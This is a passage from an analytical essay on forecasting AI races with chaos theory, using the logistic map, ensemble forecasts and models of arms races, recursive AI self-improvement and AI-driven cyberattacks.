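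The ten-year delay is a forecast of a policy's effect, so the horizon for exact paths does not rule it out. But a detailed story can show only one way the policy might work. Supporting the forecast would take an argument that the slowdown holds from many different starting points, as the ceiling of 0.7 does in the example map. Whether governments will adopt the plan is a separate forecast, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo soon changed that estimate.

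Other forecasters combine several kinds of prediction. The essay *Situational Awareness* predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027 and drew conclusions about competition between states. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction rated wrong was that open-source models would fade. This matters for the essay's geopolitical argument because, if strong models are freely available, a state has more rivals to watch and less to gain from guarding its own models.

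The longest forecasting record found is from the State of AI Report, which graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Each covered events in the following year, and most were not about racing. The report counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate of 48 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how bold the forecasts were, but it suggests that year-ahead predictions of events in AI are neither hopeless nor reliable, whether or not anything in the field is chaotic.

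Drexler argues that secrecy and new algorithms make next year's developments harder to foresee than long-term capabilities. He expects advanced AI to eventually bring a predictable set of capabilities in a predictable order, because some depend on others. Provably secure software comes first, since AI is already good at coding and proving theorems. Ways for states to check on each other without revealing secrets come next, because they need trustworthy software. Enormous manufacturing capacity comes later, and mass deployment of verifiably defensive weapons comes last, because it needs all the rest. Faster progress would shorten the intervals without changing the order.

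This forecast is plausible, and the horizon for predicting exact paths does not limit it. But Drexler gives no dates, so it would take a long time to prove the forecast wrong. Its steps may also depend on one another less than it assumes. A frightened government might deploy defensive systems in large numbers without waiting for provably secure software. And we could know what advanced AI will eventually make possible without knowing whether the race will escalate before then.

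### A trend that held and then broke

Epoch AI's index is a good test of trend forecasts. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year.

At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have drawn a line from OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, to GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1 in December 2025. Extending the line to 9 June 2026 gives 162.4. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5. The intervals are wide, so a match this close is partly luck, but the forecast was very good six months ahead, which is three or four updates.

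The same line gives 168.6 for 9 November. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that day and raised the record to 174, according to the organisation Globaia's chart of Epoch's data. That record was more than four months ahead of the line. In the August update, Halstead had warned that rumoured untapped gains in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, might push progress above the trend in 2026. One record is not enough to establish a new trend or its cause.

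The break in 2024 was larger. A forecaster who extended the old trend of 6 points a year from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 132.7 that September would have predicted about 143 for June 2026, almost 20 points too low. The forecast would have missed because a new kind of model arrived, not because a tiny error grew. In a straight-line trend, an error in the starting score shifts every later forecast by the same amount, and the effect of an error in the slope grows only in proportion to time. Trend forecasters therefore have to watch for changes in how developers build models, which they would not detect by measuring the current score more accurately.

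The best score can also rise smoothly while the lead changes erratically. Globaia counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one developer to another. A forecaster could have predicted the best score quite well over that period without knowing who would hold it. The score also doesn't measure how intensely developers are racing. But if the danger line is a level of capability, the trend gives a rough date for crossing it. The line from 2025 reaches a score of 180 in August 2027, while the same slope from the November record reaches it in April.

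### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The best-known calculation of a forecast horizon in the debate about AI concerns pinball. Heninger considers an idealised table with three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the next, and a ball that never slows down. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d, it hits the bumper at a slightly different point, where the direction of the surface differs by at least d/R, with R being the bumper's radius. The bounce doubles that difference, so by the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next bumper, it is off by at least 2Ld/R, or 5d.

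So the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces even that error has grown to 2.4 cm, so a ball that should hit the middle of a bumper may miss it entirely. The horizon formula gives a similar result. With an exponent of ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce, and an error limit of 2 cm, the horizon is 11.9 bounces. If the ball's position were measured by a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the horizon would be 3.3 bounces. Making the measurement a million times more precise therefore adds fewer than nine bounces.

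Heninger concludes that a superintelligence would soon reach the same limit, and that nobody can plan a consistently successful strategy around something unpredictable. Critics accept the arithmetic but reject the inference that a limit on prediction is also a limit on skill. Heninger also describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and send it back. They avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic, so they can play extremely well without predicting 12 bounces.

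Frequent correction also gets around the limit. The plasma in a fusion reactor is highly unstable, yet engineers can hold it in place with simple, fast controllers. In the example map at r = 4, someone who measures the intensity to within 0.01 in every cycle can predict the next cycle's intensity to within about 0.04, however long the race lasts. Someone who can also intervene may need to make only small adjustments, like those that Pentek and colleagues used to steady their model of several nations.

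For pinball, these replies show convincingly that a short forecast horizon does not by itself prevent good control, as long as the controller stays in contact with the system and can act in time.

### What steering means in a race

A government or laboratory can act in time only if it can notice a change, agree on a response and carry it out within the forecast horizon. Suppose the horizon is three two-month cycles, or six months. If a developer uses a new model internally for six weeks before anyone outside learns of it, a quarter of that time is gone. An emergency order might still take effect in time, but a treaty that takes two years to negotiate would not.

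Governments can sometimes move quickly. In mid-2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos model, fearing that people could bypass its safeguards. *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* reports that the government then eased the controls after daily negotiations with the company. OpenAI also withheld GPT-5.6 from the public for a time at the government's demand. Daily talks are fast enough for a six-month horizon. But release controls do not stop a company from developing its next model or using its current one internally, and they do not steady a rival abroad.

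A race also differs from pinball because it has more than one player. When one state corrects its course, its rival may see a threat and respond. Watching each other more closely could therefore calm the race or make it more chaotic, depending on how the rivals use the information. A response meant to stop the swings would make them larger if it came too late or went too far.

Keeping the reaction strength low is the equivalent of keeping the ball away from the bumpers. For instance, developers could agree in advance not to shorten their safety tests in response to a rival's release. In the example map, the race settles for any r between 1 and 3, so the rivals can benefit without forecasting its path. But they have to trust that the others are keeping to the agreement, which is why the proposal in *AI 2040* relies on verification.

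Slowing development would also help, because the horizon in months is the number of cycles multiplied by the length of each cycle. With an initial error of 0.05 and two-month cycles, the horizon is six months at r = 4. Measuring ten times more accurately would extend it to about 13 months, whereas making the cycles ten times longer would extend it to five years, if the exponent per cycle stayed the same. Larsen told Axios that the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Governments would probably still take as many months to agree on a response, but far less would change in that time.

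## Find the regime predictions that survive chaos

We can often find levels that a chaotic race will never reach, even though nobody can work out where it will be in cycle 40. In the example map, the intensity never exceeds r/4 after the first step, because x (1 − x) is never more than a quarter. If the danger line is at 0.95, the race cannot cross it as long as r is below 3.8. At r = 3.7, for example, the race is chaotic and small errors grow exponentially, but no path rises above 0.925.

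### Limits that hold on every path

An analyst can rule out a crossing without knowing the starting intensity or the exact value of r. Even if the reaction strength r changes from one cycle to the next, the intensity stays below 0.95 as long as r never reaches 3.8. If unexpected outside shocks can add as much as 0.02 to the intensity in any cycle, the ceiling rises from r/4 to r/4 + 0.02, and r has to stay below 3.72.

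Once a race has been running for a while, it also has a floor, which is the level it falls to right after the highest possible peak. At r = 3.7 that peak is 0.925 and the next value is 0.257, so the race never falls below 0.257. Even without knowing the race's path, a policy maker can rule out that it will die out by itself. At r = 4 the floor is zero and the race can almost die out, as it did when the first analyst's run fell to 0.0225.

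Sometimes even a forecast for a specific cycle survives chaos. At r = 3.6 the map is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.18, but nearly every race ends up alternating between two bands, one from 0.324 to 0.600 and one from 0.788 to 0.900. Once a race has settled into this pattern, its band remains predictable even though its position within the band does not. A settled race that is in the upper band in cycle 20 will be there in cycle 100 and in the lower band in cycle 101. If the danger line is at 0.7, a forecaster can therefore tell whether the race will be above it in any future cycle.

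### Whether, but not when

At r = 4 the ceiling is 1, so it does not keep races below the line at 0.95. Nearly every race eventually crosses that line because its angle doubles in each cycle.

The angle divided by 180 degrees can be written as a binary fraction. Each cycle doubles the angle, which moves every digit one place to the left. The digit that passes the point drops out because the intensities repeat every 180 degrees. The intensity is above 0.96 whenever the digits after the point begin with 0111 or 1000. For example, a starting intensity of 0.3000 corresponds to an angle of 33.2 degrees, which gives the binary fraction 0.0010111... After three cycles, the first three digits are gone, the rest begin with 0111, and the intensity is 0.994.

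Almost every number contains these patterns somewhere, just as almost every endless series of coin tosses contains a tail followed by three heads. There are exceptions, such as the steady state at 0.75 (60 degrees, or 0.010101… in binary), but a start picked at random has no chance of being one of them. When the pattern comes up is another matter, because it depends on digits that the measurement has not reached. Beyond the forecast horizon, the forecaster knows only that more crossings will come. (How often they come in the long run is a question for ensembles.)

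The same holds for any chaotic race with r above 3.8, because nearly every path eventually gets arbitrarily close to its ceiling. So we can say firmly whether the race will ever cross 0.95 when r is above or below 3.8, even though the map is chaotic on both sides.

### Asking arms race models about settings

Saperstein's rankings of different worlds by the width of their stable ranges are also predictions about regimes. *Chaos, Complexity and Deterrence* (Valle 2000), a student paper from the US National War College, lists the results: a world of three powers is less stable than one of two, democracies are more peaceful than other states, and states that balance one another through alliances are more stable than states that arm alone.

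Chaos does not invalidate these comparisons, but they have two other weaknesses. A wide chaotic range is harmless if no real state comes near it, so width alone is a poor measure of risk. Valle repeats Saperstein's observation that stable ranges tend to shrink as a modeller adds variables. A three-power model has more variables than a two-power model, so some of its extra instability may come from the number of variables rather than the presence of a third power.

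Valle's own model of deterrence shows how easily one can pick the wrong setting. In it, c is a country's military capability, d is deterrence and w is the country's will as its adversary perceives it:

next d of country Y = w c (1 − c) − d, with w, c and d of country X

next c of country Y = a c (1 − c) + b, with c of country X

A second pair of equations, with the countries swapped, completes the model. The setting a is a country's tendency to react to its adversary's capability, and b is a minimum level of capability. Perceived will, w, does not appear in the equations for capability, so it does not affect how capability changes. It affects deterrence only as a multiplier, which cannot create or remove chaos. Valle nevertheless concludes that perceived will determines where the chaos lies, and discusses how the United States could strengthen that will. If b is zero and the two countries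 are alike, the capability equation is the example map with r = a. Chaos then becomes possible when a passes 3.57, whatever the value of w, so preventing it requires lowering a.

### The missile defence model

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against Soviet missiles. Its supporters hoped that both superpowers would come to rely on defences and cut their offensive weapons. In *A Nonlinear Dynamical Model of the Impact of SDI*, Saperstein and Mayer-Kress (1988) tested that hope with a map that tracks three numbers for each side: its intercontinental missiles, its defences against missiles, and its weapons for attacking the other side's defences, such as anti-satellite weapons. They ran the map under various scenarios, or assumptions about its settings, and added random fluctuations to the build-up rates to represent the unpredictability of human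 decisions.

For most combinations of settings, introducing defences prolonged the offensive race and tended to raise economic costs and risk. Offensive weapons declined only if each missile carried far fewer warheads than missiles of the time, or if the weapons became much less accurate.

The first exception plausibly arises because an attacker with multi-warhead missiles can outbuild the defence cheaply. If a missile carries ten warheads and a defender needs one interceptor per warhead, each new missile requires ten new interceptors. With one warhead per missile, the attacker loses that advantage. Accuracy may matter because accurate warheads can destroy missiles in their silos, which gives each side a reason to own more missiles.

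When either the offensive or the defensive build-up accelerated strongly, the solutions became unstable. Saperstein and Mayer-Kress interpreted this as a transition to chaos. Instability can also mean a regular cycle or runaway growth, so their interpretation needs the same checks as any other claim of chaos. The finding about defences does not depend on that interpretation, because it comes from settings where the solutions stayed stable.

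The model thus produced a usable answer to a policy question without predicting how many missiles anyone would have in any year. It is harder to judge how far to trust that answer, because "most combinations" means most of those the modellers tried, and a different selection could change the count. The answer was also never tested, since the United States never built the shield and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The two exceptions are probably the most useful part, because they are conditions that negotiators could try to bring about.

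### When self-improvement amplifies

Two AI models from 2026 have a boundary as their main result. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when AI that helps to build better AI becomes a self-amplifying process. The answer is a ratio, which Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number:

R = χa / σ

The recursive gain, a, is the rate at which an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Suppose a small improvement would raise research productivity by 6 per cent, half of that gain reaches the next system, and the same improvement makes further progress 4 per cent harder. R is then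 3/4, or 0.75.

If one run of the model starts with slightly more capable AI than another, the difference between the runs shrinks when R is below 1 and grows when R is above 1. This growth is not chaos, because capability in the model only rises. Within one research paradigm, the growth eventually stops, because σ rises without limit near the frontier and pushes R back below 1.

More money or more researchers do not change R in the basic model, since they speed up the feedback and the hardening equally. The delay before an improvement feeds back does not change which side of the boundary the model is on either, whereas crossing the critical delay in Richardson's equations does. The delay does limit how fast the difference between two runs can grow, to a rate of at most ln R per delay. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the difference takes at least ten months to double, however much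 the developer spends.

Burtsev illustrates the model with four values of the recursive gain, R. In the model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies halfway to the frontier and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. The 24 years in the first row are an assumption based on expert surveys, and the other times follow from it. The highest value of R comes from the paper's formula.

| Recursive gain (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
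|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With these settings, the boundary lies at a gain of about 2.84, and the race doesn't change sharply there. At a gain of 3, R is above 1 only while capability is between about 11 and 30 per cent of the way to the frontier, and it falls below 1 again well before AGI. A forecaster who put this race on the wrong side of the boundary would get the dates only slightly wrong. The strength of the feedback matters much more than whether R has just passed 1.

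### Two laboratories

Burtsev also allows improvements to spread between laboratories, through publications, shared software or people who change jobs. Let A and B be the reproduction numbers of two laboratories on their own, and let C and D be the corresponding numbers for what each gains from the other. For a pair, the general formula (the spectral radius of a matrix) becomes:

R of the pair = (A + B)/2 + √[((A − B)/2)² + CD]

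If A = 0.8 and B = 0.6, neither laboratory amplifies alone. When C and D are both 0.3, the pair's R is 0.7 + √(0.01 + 0.09), or about 1.02, so the two amplify together. When C and D are both 0.25, the pair's R is about 0.97, which is too low for them to amplify together.

When A and B are both below 1, the pair amplifies if CD is greater than (1 − A)(1 − B). This is Richardson's condition, with the transfers C and D in place of the reaction terms and the shortfalls 1 − A and 1 − B in place of restraint. If only one laboratory learns from the other, CD is zero, and the pair cannot amplify however much that laboratory learns.

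Burtsev simulates networks of three actors. In an open ecosystem, research effort is 20 per cent below the reference level, but improvements spread easily between actors. In a global competition, effort is 20 per cent above the reference level, improvements spread less easily and the feedback delay is twice as long. The competitors reach AGI sooner, after 9.0 years instead of 9.75, but then take 4.4 years to reach superintelligence, compared with 2.8 in the open ecosystem. The intensity of a race is therefore a poor guide to how sharply capability will accelerate later. An agreement to share research could calm the rivalry and still bring the network closer to the boundary, if the shared research makes AI better at AI research.

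Nobody has yet measured a, χ and σ for real laboratories, and Burtsev presents the numbers as illustrations. R also cannot be inferred from a benchmark trend, because progress can be fast with R below 1 if the race is well funded, and can look ordinary when R has just passed 1.

### A line between containment and runaway

The other boundary separates two quite different futures. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model cyberattackers and defenders who both use AI. Attackers have a capability a, and defenders build up a stock of prevention P by revoking credentials, removing dangerous tools and closing off weak points:

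da/dt = a (μ e^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξa

Without prevention, attackers' capability grows at rate μ and becomes obsolete at rate δ. Prevention slows this growth with strength θ because it leaves less to attack. Defenders add prevention at rate π, while attackers open up new weak points at rate ξ per unit of capability.

In the worked example (μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, π = 0.3, ξ = 0.5), attackers lose ground whenever P is above 1.61, and prevention grows whenever a is below 0.60. If both conditions hold, each keeps the other true, so the race is contained for good. If P is below 1.61 and a is above 0.60, those conditions also keep each other true, and the race runs away. A forecaster can identify either case by comparing P and a with these thresholds, without running a simulation.

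In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on which side of a dividing line the race starts on. The line can be calculated exactly, because the quantity π ln a − ξa + (μ/θ) e^(−θP) + δP stays constant along every path while any prevention remains.

| Attackers' capability at the start | Prevention needed for containment |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.61 |
| 0.9 | 2.47 |
| 1.2 | 3.36 |

An early fall in attackers' capability can be misleading. If capability starts at 0.9 and prevention at 2.4, just short of the required 2.47, capability falls at first. But prevention falls too, and it drops below 1.61 before capability reaches 0.60. Capability then grows without limit. Doubling the rate at which defenders add prevention would have avoided this by cutting the requirement at a capability of 0.9 to about 1.00.

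Some measures work on every path, like the ceiling in the example map. In the model, the rate of irreversible catastrophes is proportional to a e^(−θP), so for any fixed stock of prevention it rises with attackers' capability. If defenders remove the means of causing the catastrophe, for instance by deleting a tool that could wipe the records, the rate is zero at every level of capability. This only helps where defenders can do without the tool.

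Nagaraj and Lee derive another boundary, for the cost of detecting attacks. Detection has to keep up with attackers' capability. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and their other numbers, its total cost is 0.5/(0.1 − g), where g is the yearly growth rate of that capability. A budget of 8 is enough up to a growth rate of 3.75 per cent. At 5 per cent the cost is 10, which a larger budget would cover. The cost grows without limit only as growth approaches 10 per cent, so Nagaraj and Lee overstate their result when they conclude that no finite budget suffices beyond 3.75 per cent.

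All these numbers are illustrative, and the runaway growth has no limit only because the model doesn't constrain the attackers. The two-way comparison is more robust than the exact line because it depends only on the levels at which each side starts to lose ground.

### Errors near a boundary

A definite prediction can be wrong if the model's settings are slightly off. At r = 3.75, the example map never exceeds 0.9375, so it never crosses the danger line at 0.95. At r = 3.85, less than 3 per cent higher, nearly every race ends up moving through three narrow bands in turn. The top band runs from 0.957 to 0.963, so the race crosses the danger line every third cycle from then on.

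Real estimates of r are unlikely to be that precise. The analyst who measured 0.30 as 0.35, and so got an r of 3.69 instead of 4, would forecast a ceiling of 0.92 for a race that will cross 0.95 repeatedly. A regime forecast therefore has to allow for error in r. An estimate of 3.5, give or take 0.2, rules out a crossing, but with an estimate of 3.75, give or take 0.1, the forecaster has to leave the question open.

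Whether the race is chaotic at all depends even more sensitively on r. The window around r = 3.83 has chaos close by on both sides, and there are infinitely many narrower windows. Mathematicians have proved that every interval of r between 3.57 and 4, however short, contains values with a stable cycle, but chaotic values still make up a substantial share of the range. If an analyst knows r only to within some error, no amount of computing will settle whether the true value is chaotic.

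Many decisions do not depend on whether the race repeats itself. A change in the fifth decimal place of r can alter that, but the ceiling on the race changes gradually, rising only from 0.957 to 0.962 across the whole window from r = 3.8284 to r = 3.8495. Forecasters should therefore predict the ceiling when they have the choice.

Settings can also change during a race. Faber and Koppelaar point out that a race can return from chaos to stability only if the settings change, and that a model fitted to past data doesn't explain why they would. Forecasting that a race will stay in its regime therefore also means forecasting laws, budgets and technology. The ceiling requires a weaker assumption, because it holds however r changes, as long as r stays below 3.8.

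### When the end state itself is unpredictable

In the containment model, the border between the two outcomes is a smooth curve, and only races that start close to it are hard to predict. Other borders can make outcomes much harder to predict, as the example map shows at r = 3.83. Nearly every race there settles into a repeating cycle of three intensities: 0.957, 0.156 and 0.505. If the rivals review the race at every third step, they will find the same intensity each time once the race has settled. Which of the three they find depends on where the race started.

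| Starting intensity | Intensity at every later review |
|---|---|
| 0.2500 | 0.957 |
| 0.2580 | 0.156 |
| 0.2601 | 0.505 |
| 0.2628 | 0.957 |
| 0.2670 | 0.505 |
| 0.2800 | 0.156 |

The reviewers would see a permanent emergency if the race started at 0.2628, but a nearly inactive race if it started at 0.2580. The outcomes alternate more and more rapidly as the starting value approaches 0.2611, from which the race would jump exactly to its unstable steady state. Each band in the table is on the opposite side of that point from the previous band and about 1.8 times closer to it. The gaps between bands contain further bands at every magnification, which makes the border between the outcomes a fractal.

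Better measurement helps little when the border is fractal. The share of starting points whose end state is uncertain generally shrinks in proportion to the measurement error raised to some power. For a smooth border the power is 1, so an error ten times smaller leaves a tenth as many uncertain cases. For a fractal border the power is smaller, and if it is 0.2, leaving a tenth as many requires an error 100,000 times smaller. The regime is then unpredictable in practice, even though no run is chaotic once it has settled.

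Coarser predictions still hold. All six races in the table cross 0.95 every third cycle, and none exceeds 0.9575. Only the timing of the crossings relative to the reviews is uncertain. Rivals who met every cycle would see the same pattern wherever the race had started.

An analyst can find out which kind of border a model has by running many pairs of starting points a small distance apart, counting the pairs that reach different end states, then halving the distance and counting again. If the count also halves, the border is smooth and spending on better data will improve the forecast. If the count hardly falls, the money is better spent on changing the settings so that only one end state remains.

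## Run ensembles and allow for errors in the model

A forecaster who cannot tell where a chaotic race will be in cycle 12 may still be able to tell how likely it is to be above a danger line. The usual way to find out is to run an ensemble:

1. Vary the starting point within its measurement error.
2. Vary the settings, such as the reaction strength, within theirs.
3. Vary the equations, using each version that is about as plausible as the original.
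4. Report the spread of the results as well as the average.
5. Score the forecasts once the outcomes are in, and compare them with a simple rule of thumb.

Varying the starting point accounts for chaos. But the model's settings and equations can be wrong even when the starting point is exact, and philosophers of science disagree about how much those errors undermine forecasts.

### Many starting points

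Suppose an analyst estimates the current intensity at 0.3000, give or take 0.0005, and runs the example map at r = 4 from thousands of starting points spread evenly over that interval. The danger line is at 0.9.

| Release cycle | Lowest run | Highest run | Share of runs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.289 | 0.354 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.313 | 0.587 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.859 | 1.000 | 89% |
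| 10 | 0.000 | 0.483 | 0% |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 13% |
| 12 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 18% |
| 14 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 20% |

In cycle 10 the runs cover almost half the range, so a forecast of the exact intensity would be nearly useless. But none of the runs is above the line, so a minister who only wants to know whether the intensity will be above it gets a firm answer. By cycle 12 the runs cover the whole range, and the share above the line soon settles at about 20 per cent.

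That figure follows from the doubling of the angle. After many doublings the angles are spread evenly, and since angles on either side of 90 degrees give the same intensity, we can count them all as lying between 0 and 90. An intensity above 0.9 corresponds to an angle above 71.6 degrees, which leaves 18.4 degrees out of 90. In radians:

long-run share above 0.9 = 1 − (2/π) arcsin(√0.9) ≈ 0.205

The share is the same for nearly every starting point, so it is also the best forecast for cycle 100 or cycle 1,000. It serves the same purpose as historical averages in weather forecasting.

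The average of the runs is much less useful because, on its own, it suggests a moderate race, which rarely occurs. The average settles at 0.5, but the race spends most of its time near the top or bottom of the range, and only about 6 per cent of cycles come within 0.05 of the average.

An ensemble also needs enough runs. If an event's true chance is 20 per cent, an ensemble of 50 runs will typically estimate it at between 9 and 31 per cent. With 1,000 runs, the range narrows to between 17 and 23 per cent.

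### Many settings

More runs do not help if the reaction strength, r, is wrong. In the three-step cycle at r = 3.83, only the peak of 0.957 is above 0.9, so exactly one third of steps are above that level. An analyst who believes r is 4 will get 20 per cent, whether they use a thousand starting points or ten million.

| r | Long-run behaviour | Share of cycles above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Four-step cycle | 0% |
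| 3.6 | Chaos in two bands | 0% |
| 3.74 | Five-step cycle | 20% |
| 3.83 | Three-step cycle | 33% |
| 4 | Chaos | 20.5% |

The share does not rise steadily with r, so trying only the lowest and highest plausible values is not enough. An analyst who tried only r = 3.5 and r = 4 would conclude that the share lies between 0 and 20 per cent and would miss the worst case, which occurs at a value of r between those two.

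Showing the results for each setting is better than merging them. If r is equally likely to be 3.83 or 4, the merged share of cycles above the line is 27 per cent. That is a reasonable probability for a cycle far in the future, but it doesn't describe either race. At r = 3.83, anyone who has watched the race for a few cycles can predict which later ones will be above the line.

### Many equations

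Changing the equation can matter even more. The races in the next table all have a reaction strength of 4. They differ only in how fast the rivals adjust and whether one number can represent both rivals, which the example map leaves open.

| Equation | Share of cycles above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| One number, full adjustment in each cycle (the example map) | 20.5% |
| One number, half the gap closed in each cycle | 0% |
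| Two developers, 30 per cent of the gap closed in each cycle | 100% for the leader, 0% for the follower |

These shares follow from the steady states found earlier, which are 0.75 for gradual adjustment and 0.905, just above the line, for the leading developer. Equally defensible equations therefore give answers ranging from never to always. An ensemble that uses only one of them will make the forecast look far more certain than is justified.

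No list of equations is complete, so the spread across those an analyst has tried is a lower limit on the real uncertainty.

### Scoring

The Brier score is a common measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

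If a race really runs at r = 3.83, the analyst who forecasts 20.5 per cent in every cycle scores 0.24, hardly better than someone who always answers 50 per cent. A forecast of one third in every cycle scores 0.22, and a forecaster who has noticed the three-step pattern scores 0. Forecasting from the record here works better than an ensemble of any size run at the wrong setting, so the procedure should include a comparison with a rule of thumb.

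### The demon's apprentices

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that even the slightest error in a nonlinear model's equation can ruin its probability forecasts. The paper's thought experiment starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's demon, an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world and can therefore calculate the whole future. The demon has two apprentices, who can both measure the starting point only roughly. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation, while the Freshman's equation is slightly wrong.

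Their task is to forecast the number of fish in a pond, as a share of the most it can hold, with one step per week. The Freshman uses the example map at r = 4. The true equation is:

next x = 0.9 × 4x (1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5) (x − 2x³ + x⁴)

This is less complicated than it looks. If u is the Freshman's answer, 4x (1 − x), the equation rearranges to:

next x = u − 0.02 u (1 − u)

So the Freshman is always a little too high, by 0.005 at worst, when u is 0.5.

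Each apprentice starts with the same 1,024 points close to the true state and runs them forward. The two sets of forecasts overlap fairly well after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they don't overlap at all. The Senior Apprentice's forecast still gives a fair picture of where the fish population may be, while the Freshman's gives almost no probability to the actual outcome.

We can repeat this with the race that starts at 0.3000:

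| Cycle | Freshman's equation | True equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5399 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0253 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.3458 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.3453 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.3473 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.3394 |

If each apprentice starts from every point within 0.00005 of 0.3000, then by cycle 8 the Freshman's runs lie between 0.434 and 0.461, and the Senior Apprentice's between 0.332 and 0.359. The two ranges are separate, as in the pond.

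The precise starting point makes this worse. With a starting error ten times larger, as in the first ensemble above, the Freshman's forecast for cycle 8 would have run from 0.313 to 0.587, a range that includes all the Senior Apprentice's values. The problem is that the Freshman's ensemble allows for a very small error in the starting point and none in the equation.

Frigg and colleagues repeated the eight-week forecast from 2,048 random starting states to check that their first case was not just unlucky. The apprentices agreed in only about a quarter of them. The researchers measured disagreement by relative entropy, which is 0 for identical forecasts and could reach about 10.4 in this set-up. Almost half of the pairs of forecasts scored 7 or more. A score of 7 means the Freshman typically rated the outcomes in the forecast about 1,100 times as likely as they really were.

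### The pond casino

Four-week forecasts looked good enough, so in the next part of the story the Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on them. The casino divides the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal slots and pays winning bets at the reciprocal of the forecast probability. If a slot has a forecast chance of 1 per cent, a winning £1 bet on it pays £100. Those odds are fair if the forecast is right, but they would ruin the casino if the true chance were 3 per cent.

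Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each and knew no more than the Freshman. In every round, each bet a tenth of their money on slots whose forecast probabilities fell within a certain band, such as between an eighth and a quarter for one gambler. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money and the other two were broke. In 2,048 repeats with different starting states, each casino started with £1 million. Most failed within a few rounds, and the last one closed after 40.

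Frigg and colleagues trace the large losses to events that the Freshman thought very unlikely but that happened often. They propose capping the payouts. If the casino treats no event as less than 5 per cent likely, two gamblers still win. With a minimum of 10 per cent one wins, and with 20 per cent none do. The resulting numbers are no longer probabilities, because an event and its opposite can get 95 and 20 per cent, which add up to more than 100. The standard rules for decisions do not apply to such numbers, and the paper leaves open what should replace those rules.

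Weather forecasters also allow for errors in the model by adding a random error to the equation at each step. If the Freshman added errors of up to 0.005, the true race would be one of the paths the ensemble could follow. This shortens the forecast. At r = 4, an error of 0.005 grows to the limit of 0.4 in a little over six cycles, and because the equation adds a new error at each step, the forecast may become useless sooner. But a forecast that spreads out too early does less harm than one that gives a narrow range that turns out to be wrong.

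### Is the pond typical?

In 2013 Erica Thompson coined the term "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect, for the danger that a small error in a model's equations will ruin its forecasts. The argument that this effect threatens nonlinear models in general depends on structural stability. A map is structurally stable if every map close enough to it is equivalent to it, meaning that a continuous relabelling of the states turns the paths of one into the paths of the other. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some systems are not structurally stable and cannot be approximated by systems that are. From this and related results, Frigg and colleagues conclude that modellers should assume instability until they have shown otherwise. They concede that there is no rigorous proof that structural instability makes a model's probabilities misleading, but they call the step plausible.

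The philosopher Eric Winsberg has disputed this with several co-authors, mainly in defence of climate models. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) treat the case as an argument by analogy, from the pond to models in general, and look for differences that weaken the analogy. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg later attacked the comparison with the butterfly effect. According to *Climate modelling and structural stability* (Lam 2021), their main objection is that a lack of structural stability does not determine how large the error will be or how fast it will grow, whereas chaos implies an exponential rate. A model can also give good forecasts without being equivalent to the real system, because equivalence concerns the pattern of the paths and not the distance between them.

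The pond example supports this objection. Both of its equations have a single hump that peaks at exactly 1, both send 1 to 0, and neither has a stable cycle, so a continuous relabelling of intensities turns one into the other. Their forecasts still diverge within eight weeks, because ordinary chaos enlarges the small error that the wrong equation adds at every step. A lack of structural stability cannot be the cause, since the two equations are equivalent.

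If that is right, the damage from model error depends on the regime. At r = 2.8, where the race settles, the same correction, u − 0.02 u (1 − u), moves the steady state from 0.643 to 0.640, and the forecast stays accurate indefinitely.

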